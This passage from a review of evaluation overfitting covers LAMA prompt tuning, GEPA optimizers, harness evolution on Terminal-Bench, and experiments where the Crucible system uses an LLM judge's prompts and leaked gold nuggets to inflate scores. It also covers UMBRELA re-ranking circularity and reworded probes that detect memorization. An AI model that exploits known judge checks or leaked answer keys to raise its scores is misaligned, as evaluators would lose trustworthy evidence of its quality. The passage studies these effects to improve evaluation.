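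Some of the individual prompts are hard to explain any other way, though the three averages could line up by accident. To find where a person worked, "x was born in y" scored 40.25 percent and "x used to work in y" only 11.01, even though a sentence about birthplaces should not be the better way to ask about workplaces. Other gains look more legitimate. For citizenship, "x is y citizen" scored zero and "x returned to y" scored 43.58. The first template calls for "French" where the answer key has "France", so the second probably corrected the form of the answer.

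Jiang and colleagues kept their tuning facts separate from LAMA, but both sets came from Wikidata and were skewed toward the same common answers. A prompt that favours those answers scores higher on both sets, so a held-out set of this kind cannot reveal the bias. Whether the gain counts as overfitting depends on the claim. The gain is real for someone filling in Wikidata facts with the usual mix of answers, and it will carry over to more such facts, but it is misleading as a measure of what BERT knows.

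The university's assistant could pass a hidden test in the same way. If the person who writes the 100 hidden questions also draws heavily on the facilities handbook, boosting that handbook will raise the hidden score too. The gap between the public and hidden scores will then be small even if the boost makes other answers worse.

### What a learned prompt takes from its training facts

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, first introduced a more powerful prompting method, OptiPrompt, which learns numerical vectors that take the place of words. This is prompt tuning in the narrow technical sense. With 800 training facts per relation, OptiPrompt raised the smaller BERT to 48.6 percent on LAMA, against 42.2 for AutoPrompt, an earlier program that searches for ordinary tokens. AutoPrompt can produce strange prompts. Its prompt for the position a person held contains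 the words "explorers voting municipal", and BERT always completes it with "bishop".

They then asked how many of these correct answers came from BERT and how many from the training facts. As a first control, they fitted two simple classifiers to the training facts, without a language model, and tested them on LAMA. A classifier that always gave the most common answer scored 17.3 percent. Another, which linked words in the subject's name to answers, scored 24.6 percent. It had learned, for instance, that an organization with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

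The second control kept BERT's architecture but replaced all its learned weights with random numbers. This network contains no facts, so any correct answers a prompt gets from it must come from the prompt's training data. AutoPrompt got no correct answers from the random network, but OptiPrompt got some, mostly by steering the network towards the most common answer. When the researchers randomized only the vectors BERT uses to represent words, both methods got some answers right.

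These controls allowed them to divide LAMA in two. They called a fact easy if it could be predicted by the word-based classifier or by either of two BERT models that they had partly or wholly randomized and then trained on the facts. The rest were hard. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Prompts | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
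| Mined and paraphrased | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points over the hand-written prompts on easy facts and 2.4 on hard ones. Weighted by the number of facts in each group, about five sixths of its improvement came from facts that could have been guessed from the training data. For OptiPrompt, the share is closer to two thirds. Its 8.7-point gain on hard facts suggests that it also retrieves more knowledge from BERT.

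The division is only approximate. Zhong and colleagues say that some hard facts may be predictable from the training data in ways that their controls missed, and that BERT may have learned some of the easy ones in pretraining. Individual errors still support the overall finding. Antarctica is the answer to 72 percent of the questions about continents, and the prompts from both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt led BERT to place Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

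An outsider cannot randomize the weights of a commercial model, but the first control requires only the probes. An evaluator can fit a simple classifier to the public questions and answers and see how many hidden answers it predicts. If it predicts many of them, the hidden set has regularities that a tuned prompt could exploit, and a small gap between public and hidden scores is less reassuring.

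### Automatic prompt optimizers

BERT's guesses had to fit into one blank. Current optimizers write long instructions for models that search, reason and produce whole reports. A widely used one is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe as a search guided by written reflection. It works as follows:

1. It divides the available tasks into a feedback set and a selection set.
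2. It picks one of the prompts found so far, favouring those that are the best on many individual selection tasks.
3. It runs this prompt on a few feedback tasks. A language model reads the full record, including the scores and any written comments from the scoring program, and rewrites the prompt.
4. If the new prompt does better on those few tasks, GEPA scores it on the selection set and adds it to the pool.
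5. When the budget of runs is gone, it returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

The model that rewrites the prompts receives only feedback tasks, so it cannot copy answers from the selection tasks. The winner's selection score is still partly luck, because GEPA chose the winner by that score.

Agrawal and colleagues say that GEPA generalizes well, and report that it beat a reinforcement learning method by an average of 6 percent on separate test questions from six tasks. One prompt it produced, for the second search in a two-step retrieval system, is mostly general advice, such as to look for related documents that the first search missed. But the prompt also gives the example query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", which looks like a leftover from a particular question.

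*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* studies an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. The researchers gave the prompt optimizer GEPA 24 feedback tasks and 24 selection tasks, with no topic in common. The reward rose by 0.202 on the selection tasks, from 0.672 to 0.874, but by only 0.079 on the 500 test tasks (95 percent confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). The new prompt did better on 287 of the test tasks, worse on 147 and the same on 66. Two further runs of the optimizer also produced significant test gains, and the average gain over all three runs was 0.107.

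Nearly half the words in the winning prompt were an answer key to the feedback questions. An inspector reading the prompt would have wrongly blamed this key for the poor transfer. The selection tasks covered other topics, so the key could not have raised the score on them. When the researchers tested the prompt on the questions in the key and on 96 new questions about the same articles, the memorized answers earned no extra reward. One likely reason is that the reward depends mainly on the quality of the citations, and an answer copied from a prompt comes without a source.

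A hand-written prompt with the same advice about searching and citing as the tuned prompt reproduced most of the gain. The gain also persisted when an LLM judge from a different model family scored the reports, which makes it less likely that the prompt was only overfitted to one judge.

Another experiment in the paper varied the feedback. The scoring program normally gave the optimizer an assessment of each aspect of the report's citation quality, with reasons. When the researchers reduced this to a single number, the optimized prompts did worse than the starting prompt on new topics. This is consistent with the theory behind the Ladder and Thresholdout, which restrict feedback from hidden probes, because the feedback here came from tasks the optimizer was allowed to use. Explanations of failures helped it find general remedies instead of guessing from a number. The researchers ran each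 form of feedback only twice, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Other experiments suggest that transfer varies a good deal with the task and the amount of data. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, about two thirds of the average gain carried over to the test examples, but results differed widely between benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the gains were 2.9 points on the tuning examples and 2.6 on the test examples. On the other benchmarks, they were 15.0 and 8.9. Twelve runs improved on the tuning examples, and three of these did worse on the test, though only by one example each.

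*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) examines how well a small selection set ranks prompts. For each of 34 combinations of model and benchmark, the researchers tested up to about a dozen of the optimizer's highest-scoring prompts on new examples. The median correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.20, and the correlation was positive in 21 of the 34 cases. The prompt that the optimizer had chosen beat the average of its rivals by a median of 1.7 points. The correlation was weak partly because the new scores were also noisy, as they came from only 40 examples. The ranking still contained some information, but the selection scores usually did not hold up on new data.

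Tuning can also make a system worse. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA had only 30 training examples, and its prompts scored 34.0 percent on the test, while the original prompt scored 62.4. The test had only 50 questions, but a 28-point fall is too large to put down to chance. *MAGE* calls it severe overfitting, which is plausible with so few examples. However, the new prompt could also have scored badly because it broke something basic, such as the format of the answers. Telling these explanations apart would also require the scores on the 30 training examples. If the new prompt did badly on those too, the optimizer failed for some reason other than overfitting.

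### Harness evolution on Terminal-Bench

Some programs now rewrite an agent's entire harness, a process researchers call *harness evolution*. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) objects that earlier studies searched for better harnesses on the same benchmark tasks they used for the final score. *TransHarness* (2026) gives the example of Meta-Harness, one of the best-known methods, which used Terminal-Bench 2 for both the search and the final score.

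Wang and colleagues used version 2.1 of that benchmark, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and averaged the results over two runs. Every agent began with a minimal harness that had a single tool for running commands. Harness evolution then went through five rounds:

1. The agent attempts every task once with the current harness.
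2. A summarizing agent reads the records and writes a report on each task, explaining why the attempt failed or succeeded.
3. A third agent, the meta agent, reads the reports along with the record of earlier rounds and edits the harness.
4. The next round starts with the edited harness.

If the benchmark's tests are available during the search, the reports include each attempt's result, and the method finally keeps the harness with the highest average score. The researchers compared it with two simpler ways to use five attempts. In repeated sampling, the agent solves each task five times from scratch, and the tests pick out a successful solution if there is one. In sequential refinement, each attempt can learn from the previous one. The harness stays the same in both. Averaged over the three models, the percentages were:

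| Method | Single attempt | At least one success in five |
|---|---|---|
| Initial harness | 67.6 | not measured |
| Repeated sampling | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 69.7 | 79.0 |

The difference between 69.7 and 82.0 exaggerates how far harness evolution falls behind repeated sampling. Repeated sampling has the same score in both columns because that score already reflects the best of its five attempts, selected using the tests. The second column compares the methods more fairly, and there harness evolution trails by only three points. The remaining gap supports the view of Wang and colleagues that much of the benefit comes from making several attempts.

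An ordinary user has no tests to check answers, so the researchers repeated the comparison without them, and the model had to choose the best of its own five solutions. Repeated sampling scored 72.3 percent, the initial harness 68.2 percent and harness evolution 67.4 percent. For GPT-5.4, editing the harness without reliable feedback lowered the score from 75.3 to 69.7 percent.

Harness evolution could still be the better choice. Its users run the search once and can then use the improved harness on any number of new tasks, while repeated sampling requires five attempts at each task. This advantage exists only if the harness works on tasks that the search did not use.

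Wang and colleagues divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing among the resulting harnesses and 34 for the final test. Averaged over the models, the initial and evolved harnesses both scored 63.2 percent on the final tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Each of these changes is smaller than the 2.9 points that one task is worth. Doubling the number of rounds for Claude Opus 4.6 did not help, and its score went from 63.3 to 63.0.

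Wang and colleagues conclude that harness evolution is prone to severe overfitting. Their own figures support a weaker conclusion. When they searched and tested on all 89 tasks, the evolved harness beat the initial one by only 2.1 points on single attempts, and the gain on held-out tasks was zero. If we use the initial harness as the reference system, the excess that could count as overfitting is therefore about two points. (This is a rough figure, because the two experiments produced different harnesses.)

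The held-out test is also too small to detect a difference of this size. It has 204 pairs of attempts across the three models and two runs. If the old and new harness give different results in a fifth of those pairs, the average change has a standard error of about three points, so the test could easily have missed a true gain of two or three. The selection set was also small. Each of its ten tasks moves a harness's score by ten points, so a good harness may lose to a worse one by luck. The experiment does show that five rounds of search produced no large improvement on either the search tasks or new ones.

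Many of the edits were sensible. The meta agent told the solving agent to produce its output early, copy fragile files before changing them and recheck the instructions at the end. When written advice stopped helping, the meta agent added code that warned about the remaining time or prevented the solving agent from finishing without the required files.

A variant that adapts a separate harness to each task wrote far more specific notes. For one task it recorded which version of a proof assistant to install, and for another it copied facts about a dataset into the prompt. Wang and colleagues say that such edits mostly memorize fixes. A capable agent could have worked out much of this during a single attempt, and the hardest tasks stayed unsolved. Prompt tuning had a similar limit in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, where the original prompt and every alternative failed on the same 49 of 120 held-out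 examples.

### Evidence that an evolved harness can transfer

*HarnessCompass* (2026) reports better transfer for a harness that was evolved with GPT-5.4, then frozen and used with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Compared with a harness that could only run commands, it raised the share of tasks solved from 68.0 to 76.0 percent on the tasks used in the search and from 70.2 to 73.6 percent on held-out tasks. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to a new model and new tasks, but the 3.4-point gain on held-out tasks was less than half the 8.0-point gain on the search tasks. About the same share of the gain carried over in the deep-research experiment.

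The benefit of tuning also depends on the starting harness. A harness with one tool lacks much that engineers already consider standard, and an automatic search may recover some of it. This improves the bare harness but is of little use to a developer who already has a good one. *TransHarness* cites a test in which an evolved version of a simple harness still did worse than OpenCode, a mature coding harness, with the same model and held-out tasks. Positive transfer from a minimal harness therefore doesn't show that the same search would improve a product in use.

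More varied search tasks may help too. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) notes that the gains in earlier studies often shrank or disappeared on new tasks. Its method draws every batch of training tasks from five benchmarks in different fields, so an edit has to suit all five. The researchers measure the effect only on held-out tasks and on five other benchmarks that the first stage of the search did not use. These other benchmarks address the problem that LAMA revealed, because they are less likely to share the tuning tasks' peculiarities.

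### Adapting a harness during a long game

Wang and colleagues suspected that Terminal-Bench was unlikely to show large gains, because the models already solved most of its tasks and a single command tool was enough for many of them. They therefore also tried long games, which give an agent detailed feedback and much to discover. For the games, they used the variant that adapts the harness to one task at a time, so the agent could improve its tools while playing.

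One test used ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's collection of games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit for a level. The researchers started from VISTA, a strong harness for these games, with its memory switched off. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with this harness fixed and 77.5 when it could write its own notes, instructions and tools. Its score rose on 19 games, fell on four and stayed the same on two. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Both models had relative gains of about 80 percent.

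Much of this gain came from letting the models write tools. With notes alone, the two models reached 59.3 and 25.9. In one game, when GPT-5.6 Terra could take notes but not write tools, it kept misreading small symbols and cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions. The gains were smaller on five games and simulators from another benchmark, EdgeBench, where Claude Opus 4.8 went from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4 from 45.9 to 49.8.

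An agent that writes a tool for one game and uses it in that game is not overfitting if the task is to learn the game while playing, because it could do the same with an unpublished game. But Wang and colleagues measured the ARC-AGI-3 result only on the 25 public games, and VISTA had already achieved perfect scores on all of them with a newer model. If VISTA's developers fitted it to those games, both sides of the comparison had that advantage, so most of it should cancel out. The size of the gain on unpublished games is still unknown. It depends on whether VISTA is as good a starting point there and whether the agents can write equally useful tools for games that cannot have been in their models' training data.

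## Experiments that give a retrieval system the evaluator's secrets

In the experiments on prompt optimizers and harness evolution, researchers kept the test tasks out of tuning. In other experiments, researchers deliberately give a system information that evaluators would normally withhold, and measure how much its score rises. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of knowledge about an automatic evaluation: what it measures, its LLM judge's prompts, and the facts it checks for.

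Their concern was *circularity*, which arises when a system contains parts of the method that evaluates it. A developer may copy a judge's checks because they seem to improve the system. The judge then scores only answers that have already passed its own checks, so a high score is no longer independent evidence of quality.

### Scoring a report with nuggets

The experiment used 19 report requests from NeuCLIR, a 2024 pilot at TREC, the annual Text REtrieval Conference, where NIST compares research groups' systems on shared tasks. The pilot had ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi, along with their English machine translations. For each request, human assessors read relevant documents in the original language and wrote about 10 to 20 *gold nuggets*, which are the answer key, without help from a language model.

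Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, trace nugget evaluation back to a TREC question-answering track in 2003. Auto-ARGUE, an open-source program, now does the matching with an LLM judge. It goes through a report sentence by sentence and asks whether the sentence answers any gold nugget and whether the cited document supports it. Suppose that a request has 15 gold nuggets and a report has ten sentences, each with one citation. The four measures might come out as follows:

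| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nugget recall | Gold nuggets covered ÷ all gold nuggets | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| Nugget density | Gold nuggets covered ÷ sentences | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| Relevant sentences | Sentences that cover a nugget ÷ all sentences | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Citation support | Citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations | 8/10 = 0.80 |

### How Crucible builds a report

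For the experiment, the researchers built a retrieval system called Crucible, which writes its own nuggets and assembles a report from the answers:

1. It fetches documents for the request, summarizes them, and has a language model write questions and answers from the summaries. After merging duplicates, it keeps the most promising ones as its *system nuggets*.
2. It retrieves the documents in which it will look for answers.
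3. For each system nugget, it finds passages that contain the answer and condenses each into one self-contained sentence, with a confidence score.
4. It picks the sentences with the highest confidence for each nugget and strings them together, citing the source document after each.

One request concerns lawsuits over Roundup, a weedkiller made by Bayer. Crucible produced the system nugget "How many RoundUp cases has Bayer lost so far?" and found a passage that answered it. From that passage it produced a sentence saying that Bayer had lost three cases in which the complainant alleged that Roundup contained a carcinogenic ingredient, glyphosate. This sentence also answers a gold nugget, "What do the RoundUp lawsuits allege?" Crucible's list also included an actual gold nugget, which asked how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson.

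Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters both wrote Crucible's reports and judged them in Auto-ARGUE, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the judge's prompts from the effect of sharing its model. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) gives some idea of the second effect. It had three judges assess the same answers, some of which came from a judge's own model. Among answers that had avoided a planted false claim, a judge flagged those from its own model 4.3 percentage points less often than the other two judges did (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 6.6). Better writing by one model can't explain the difference, because all three judges saw identical answers.

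### Knowing what the evaluation measures

Dietz and colleagues tested the value of knowing the evaluation framework by comparing Crucible with GINGER, another nugget-based system, which was built for a different TREC task and evaluation program. Crucible scored 16 to 100 percent higher across the measures. They concluded that knowing the framework is likely to help.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that knowledge, because the two systems work differently. GINGER copies text spans from documents, groups them by topic and summarizes the groups. The version in the comparison used GPT-4o instead of Llama. It also produced no citations, so the researchers added them, and its citation score partly depends on how they did so.

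These details come from Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the paper that describes Crucible as a system. It also has better figures, because a bug had dropped part of Crucible's extraction prompt in the *Insider Knowledge* experiments. With the bug fixed, the results on the NeuCLIR requests were:

| System | Nugget recall | Relevant sentences | Citation support |
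|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible, no filters | 0.584 | 0.805 | 0.595 |
| Crucible, with the judge's checks | 0.562 | 0.826 | 0.932 |
| BulletPoints | 0.508 | 0.468 | 0.835 |
| GINGER | 0.230 | 0.219 | 0.450 |

After the prompt repair, Crucible leads GINGER by 32 percent on citation support and by over 260 percent on relevant sentences. If repairing a prompt can change the lead this much, the original range of 16 to 100 percent is a poor estimate of how much knowing the framework helps.

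The comparison with BulletPoints is more informative. BulletPoints was among the best systems in the 2024 pilot, so its developers also knew the task and how TREC would score it. But unfiltered Crucible found far more relevant sentences, while BulletPoints had much better citations. Systems can therefore differ greatly in design even when their developers have similar knowledge. A cleaner experiment would give two teams the same starting system and show the measures to only one team.

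Developers who know the framework can also neglect whatever it leaves out. Auto-ARGUE's four measures do not cover whether a report is well organized. Crucible joins separate sentences in order of nugget quality, which is a good way to collect nuggets but not necessarily to write a report. A sample of Crucible's output in *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025* (Dietz, Li and colleagues) connects instant noodles with heart disease, stroke and diabetes in three separate sentences, and jumps between a preservative, a pill-sized camera and the country where a study took place.

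### Filtering sentences with the judge's prompts

In the second test, Crucible ran Auto-ARGUE's checks on its candidate sentences before assembling the report. One filter discarded citations that failed the judge's support check, and any sentence left without a citation. Other filters discarded a sentence if it or its source passage failed to cover the system nugget the sentence was meant to answer. Crucible did not yet have access to the gold nuggets.

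Citation filtering raised citation support by 18 to 20 percent. Adding a check of the source passages for nugget coverage increased the gain to between 24 and 33 percent. The coverage filters raised nugget density by 11 to 140 percent and the share of relevant sentences by 3 to 7 percent. Recall mostly fell, since a filter that only removes sentences can lose nuggets but rarely add any. The density gains need cautious interpretation because removing a sentence that repeats a nugget raises density without adding information to the report.

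A rise in citation support was almost inevitable, because the filter and the judge used the same prompt and the same model. Some of the rise may still be real, since an accurate check removes bad citations whether or not the judge later applies it again. In the corrected system, the filters raised citation support from 0.595 to 0.932. After inspecting its output, Dietz and colleagues came to believe that the original citations had not been wrong. The filtered reports instead favoured passages that stated the support clearly. This makes a report easier to check, but it also suggests that the judge's scores exaggerate the improvement in accuracy. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that the near-perfect score may be due to circularity and that they worked closely with the developers of Auto-ARGUE.

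### Guessing the answer key

In the third test, Dietz and colleagues replaced Crucible's system nuggets with the gold nuggets. Nugget recall rose by 44 to 59 percent. When they added the judge's checks, all four measures reached 0.97 to 0.99.

The answer key in the GEPA experiment supplied answers without sources. With the gold nuggets, Crucible looks in the documents for a passage that supports each answer, so each answer comes with a citation. How much a leaked key helps therefore depends on what the system can do with it.

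The near-perfect scores show the most a system could gain by knowing every gold nugget, but the experiment doesn't measure how many nuggets a system can predict without a leak. The Roundup example shows that some overlap occurs even when people write the nuggets. Dietz and colleagues expect more overlap when a language model drafts the nuggets and people only filter them, since another language model may well draft the same ones. They chose NeuCLIR because it was the only public collection they knew of in which people had written all the nuggets without a language model's help.

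A system that predicts nuggets from the request and the documents is doing its job, since a good report writer anticipates what the reader will want to know. It can do the same for the next request, but a system that relies on a leaked key can't. Both get the same score on the leaked requests, so an evaluator needs new requests to tell them apart. Even on new requests, prediction is a problem if it succeeds because the system uses the same model as the program that drafts the nuggets. The report may then cover what that model tends to select instead of what matters to the reader.

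The researchers do not believe that the near-perfect scores represent real achievements. That is a reasonable inference from the design, but they did little to test it with human readers. Members of their team compared two reports on the Roundup request, one from basic Crucible and one from the version with the gold nuggets and the judge's checks, and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. Some liked the basic report's range of figures on cases and settlements, while the other report identified parties such as Bayer more clearly, and one member found its citations more faithful. Disagreement among the system's own developers over a single pair of reports is very weak evidence either way.

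### Automatic and human scores at TREC 2025

The team then entered Crucible in several TREC 2025 tracks, where it had no access to the assessors' nuggets. Auto-ARGUE checked citations in RAGTIME, a report-writing track, while human assessors checked them in the RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) track. *Insider Knowledge* reports early results in which filtering raised the automatic citation support score from 0.83 to 0.99, with all filtered variants scoring between 0.97 and 0.99. The human scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80.

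The paper that Dietz and colleagues wrote for the conference proceedings has somewhat lower automatic scores, from 0.88 to 0.97 with filtering, and it allows a comparison of matching variants:

| Crucible variant | Automatic score in RAGTIME | Human score in RAG |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.778 | not judged |
| Citation filter | 0.922 | 0.585 |
| Citation and nugget filters | 0.912 | 0.686 |
| Both filters, sentences extracted from questions only | 0.921 | 0.798 |
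| Track median | 0.772 | 0.618 |

The automatic judge gave the three filtered variants almost the same score, but their human scores differed by up to 21 points. Human assessors gave the highest score to the variant whose extraction prompt included the nugget's question but not its expected answer. Dietz and colleagues suspect that supplying the answer led the model to write sentences that the documents did not fully support. If so, the judge's filter failed to remove those sentences, and its scores did not reflect the problem.

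But the two tracks also differed in their documents, requests and scoring rules. *Insider Knowledge* says that the divergence "implies" a successful attack on the judge, while the proceedings paper says only that it may reveal a vulnerability. The more cautious wording is right, and only human scores for the RAGTIME reports could show whether the attack succeeded. No assessor judged the citations of an unfiltered run, so these results also cannot show whether human assessors would find the filtered citations better.

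Crucible beat one of the previous year's best systems on nugget scores for the NeuCLIR requests, whose gold nuggets the developers had. But in RAGTIME, where the nuggets were hidden, Crucible's coverage ranged from 0.267 to 0.348, close to the track median of 0.332. The weaker result could be due to overfitting to NeuCLIR or to stronger competitors, since most teams had another year to improve.

Some of what Crucible learned from NeuCLIR carried over to requests it had never seen. For TREC 2025, the team trained a classifier on NeuCLIR development data to recognize system nuggets that resembled human-written ones. RAGTIME coverage was 0.33 when the classifier chose the nuggets, compared with 0.27 when Crucible chose those that appeared in the most documents. The classifier had learned something general about what assessors ask for. In DRAGUN, a track about checking news articles, Crucible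 scored 0.157 to 0.173 for agreement with rubrics written by assessors, above the median of 0.108, but its reports also contradicted the rubrics more often than the median report did.

### Re-ranking with the UMBRELA judge

An earlier experiment tested circularity in search results. *UMBRELA* (2024) describes a tool that uses a language model to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compared the tool's grades with those of human assessors at TREC 2024 and concluded that the tool's grades could replace human judgments for comparing systems. Clarke and Dietz (2024) disputed this in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*.

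The argument is about Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. A tau of 1 means they put every pair of systems in the same order, 0 means they agree on half the pairs, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. Across all 75 systems, UMBRELA's ranking and the human ranking had a tau of 0.89.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA as its last step. They reordered each system's passages by the relevance grades that UMBRELA had produced for the track, scored the new rankings with those same grades, and compared the result with human judgments:

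| Systems compared | Tau for the original runs | Tau after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

In a like-for-like comparison, tau fell from about 0.85 to 0.63. The often-quoted starting figure of 0.89 covers 75 systems, while the 0.63 covers only 60. Re-ranking can't fully explain the low agreement among the best systems, since tau for the top 20 was only 0.51 before it. The value for the top five is based on only ten pairs of systems, with human judgments for 27 queries.

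Re-ranking by the same grades also makes the systems more alike and therefore harder to put in order, so some of the fall in tau might have occurred even with an independent judge. The inflated scores are clearer evidence of circularity. After re-ranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1, when UMBRELA supplied the grades, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades.

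The re-ranked results were still better than the originals according to the human assessors. UMBRELA's grades contain useful information about relevance, so a developer has good reason to use them in a system, but UMBRELA cannot then measure how much they helped.

A team from Waterloo submitted two entries to the track. For one, it pooled passages from 15 preliminary rankings and had GPT-4o grade and compare them, to exploit the automatic evaluation. That entry ranked 5th by UMBRELA's grades but 28th by human grades. For the other, the team re-ranked the track's baseline with an LLM prompt, which moved it from 7th to 3rd in the automatic ranking and from 9th to 4th in the human ranking.

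*A Large-Scale Study* partly answers such criticism. It found that human assessors were stricter than UMBRELA, but when the researchers inspected the cases, they sometimes agreed with UMBRELA. The paper also points out that people disagree with each other, and that disagreement between people and machines needs to be compared with this. That is a fair objection to treating every difference from a human grade as an error, but it doesn't explain why scores above 0.95 should correspond to human scores near 0.70. Later results also give little support for fully replacing human assessors. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), five groups submitted 36 sets of automatic relevance judgments, and the best agreed with human assessors at a rate of only 0.30 to 0.34.

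### Blinded evaluation

Dietz and colleagues recommend that evaluators share test collections through platforms that keep the evaluation blind, such as TIRA. Research groups can submit working software to TIRA instead of a file of results, and the organizers can then run that software on new or modified data. This lets others reuse a test without receiving its gold nuggets.

Hiding the nuggets removes the largest advantage in the Crucible experiment, but it can't stop a system from predicting them. Hiding the judge's prompts may be less effective, because the Waterloo entry that came 5th used a different prompt from UMBRELA's, though the same underlying model. A blinded platform that returns scores to developers also needs limits on feedback, such as the Ladder's.

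TIRA is also part of a new TREC track that compares LLM judges. In *TREC Auto-Judge*, Dietz, Farzi and colleagues proposed that teams submit judges to score anonymized entries from other tracks before the human assessments exist. The organizers can later compare the judges' rankings with the human ones. They also plan to measure circularity directly and, in the second year, to add entries designed to deceive the judges.

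*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) reports baseline results on entries from 2025. UMBRELA's ranking of the RAG entries had a tau of about 0.5 with the official leaderboard, whichever of two language models it used. Another baseline used Auto-ARGUE's citation prompt with Llama 3.1, and its ranking had a tau of only 0.465 with Auto-ARGUE's own, which came from Llama 3.3. The baseline also combined the individual verdicts differently, so the change of model may not be the main cause of the low agreement. Still, a developer with only the judge's prompt may not be able to reproduce its scores as closely as Crucible did with both the prompt and the model.

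The first full competition, TREC Auto-Judge, has no results yet. It released its test data on 26 August 2026 and extended the submission deadline to 14 October. The human assessments will become available after the TREC 2026 conference.

Dietz (2026) proposes another safeguard in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. People decide which facts, or nuggets, matter, and a language model only tidies the wording and finds matches in the reports. Dietz argues that letting the model propose nuggets considerably weakens the protection against circularity. The paper presents a prototype but doesn't test whether its nuggets are harder to guess. To help experts decide what to include, the prototype shows them existing systems' reports, with the systems' names hidden and preferably in random order. Showing experts these reports could make the nuggets easier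 to guess for any system that writes similar ones.

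## Experiments that reword the probes

An evaluator who has no hidden probes can make new ones by changing the public ones. The size of the change determines which kinds of tuning the new probes can expose. The table below shows one question from GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021, and three altered versions of it. The original and the reworded question are shortened from an example in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The other two are invented.

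| Change | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she earn a day? | $18 |
| New words | Janet gets 16 eggs daily from her ducks. Three go into breakfast and four into muffins. What is her daily income if the others fetch $2 apiece? | $18 |
| New values | Janet's ducks lay 20 eggs a day. She eats 4, bakes with 5 and sells the rest for $3 each. How much does she earn a day? | $33 |
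| New question, same specification | A school buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 48. Four teachers share the rest equally. How many does each get? | 3 |

The specification here is three steps of basic arithmetic and a whole-number answer.

Changing a probe's wording exposes anything tied to the original words, such as the university assistant's rule for "field trips" or a stored answer that the harness finds by matching text. A stored answer that the system finds by meaning passes this test because $18 is still correct, but it fails when the values change. A prompt with a recipe for this type of problem (subtract what she uses, multiply by the price) works even with new values.

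A new question makes the recipe useless. It also removes the luck in choosing the best of many prompts. If a prompt won because it happened to suit the public questions, it will still suit most of them after rewording, but it has no such advantage on new ones. A new question may be easier or harder than the original, though, and it can share the public set's regularities, such as the common answers in LAMA, which WIKI-UNI removed.

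When the values change, the wrong answers are informative too. A system that miscalculates could give any number, but one that repeats a stored answer will give $18. *LastingBench* (2025) applied this idea to questions about documents. It rewrote the questions to contradict the originals, left the documents unchanged, and counted how often a model still gave the original answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Claude 3 Haiku did so 40 percent of the time. Repeating the original answer is more direct evidence of memorization than a lower score is, although a model that overlooked the changed words would make the same mistake.

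MaxxBench similarly alters the requirements or starting code of 89 public programming tasks and updates the tests to match. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), the share of tasks solved in a single attempt fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 83.8 to 68.0 percent for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. The paper treats such drops as a sign of overfitting to specific tasks. That may be right, but the two models' scores fell by similar amounts, which would also happen if the altered tasks were harder.

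### Rewording the instructions of embedding models

An evaluator can also keep the probes fixed and reword the system's instructions, to see how much a developer could gain by choosing good instructions. Many retrieval systems search with an *embedding model*, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Some of these models also take a short instruction, such as to find passages that answer a question.

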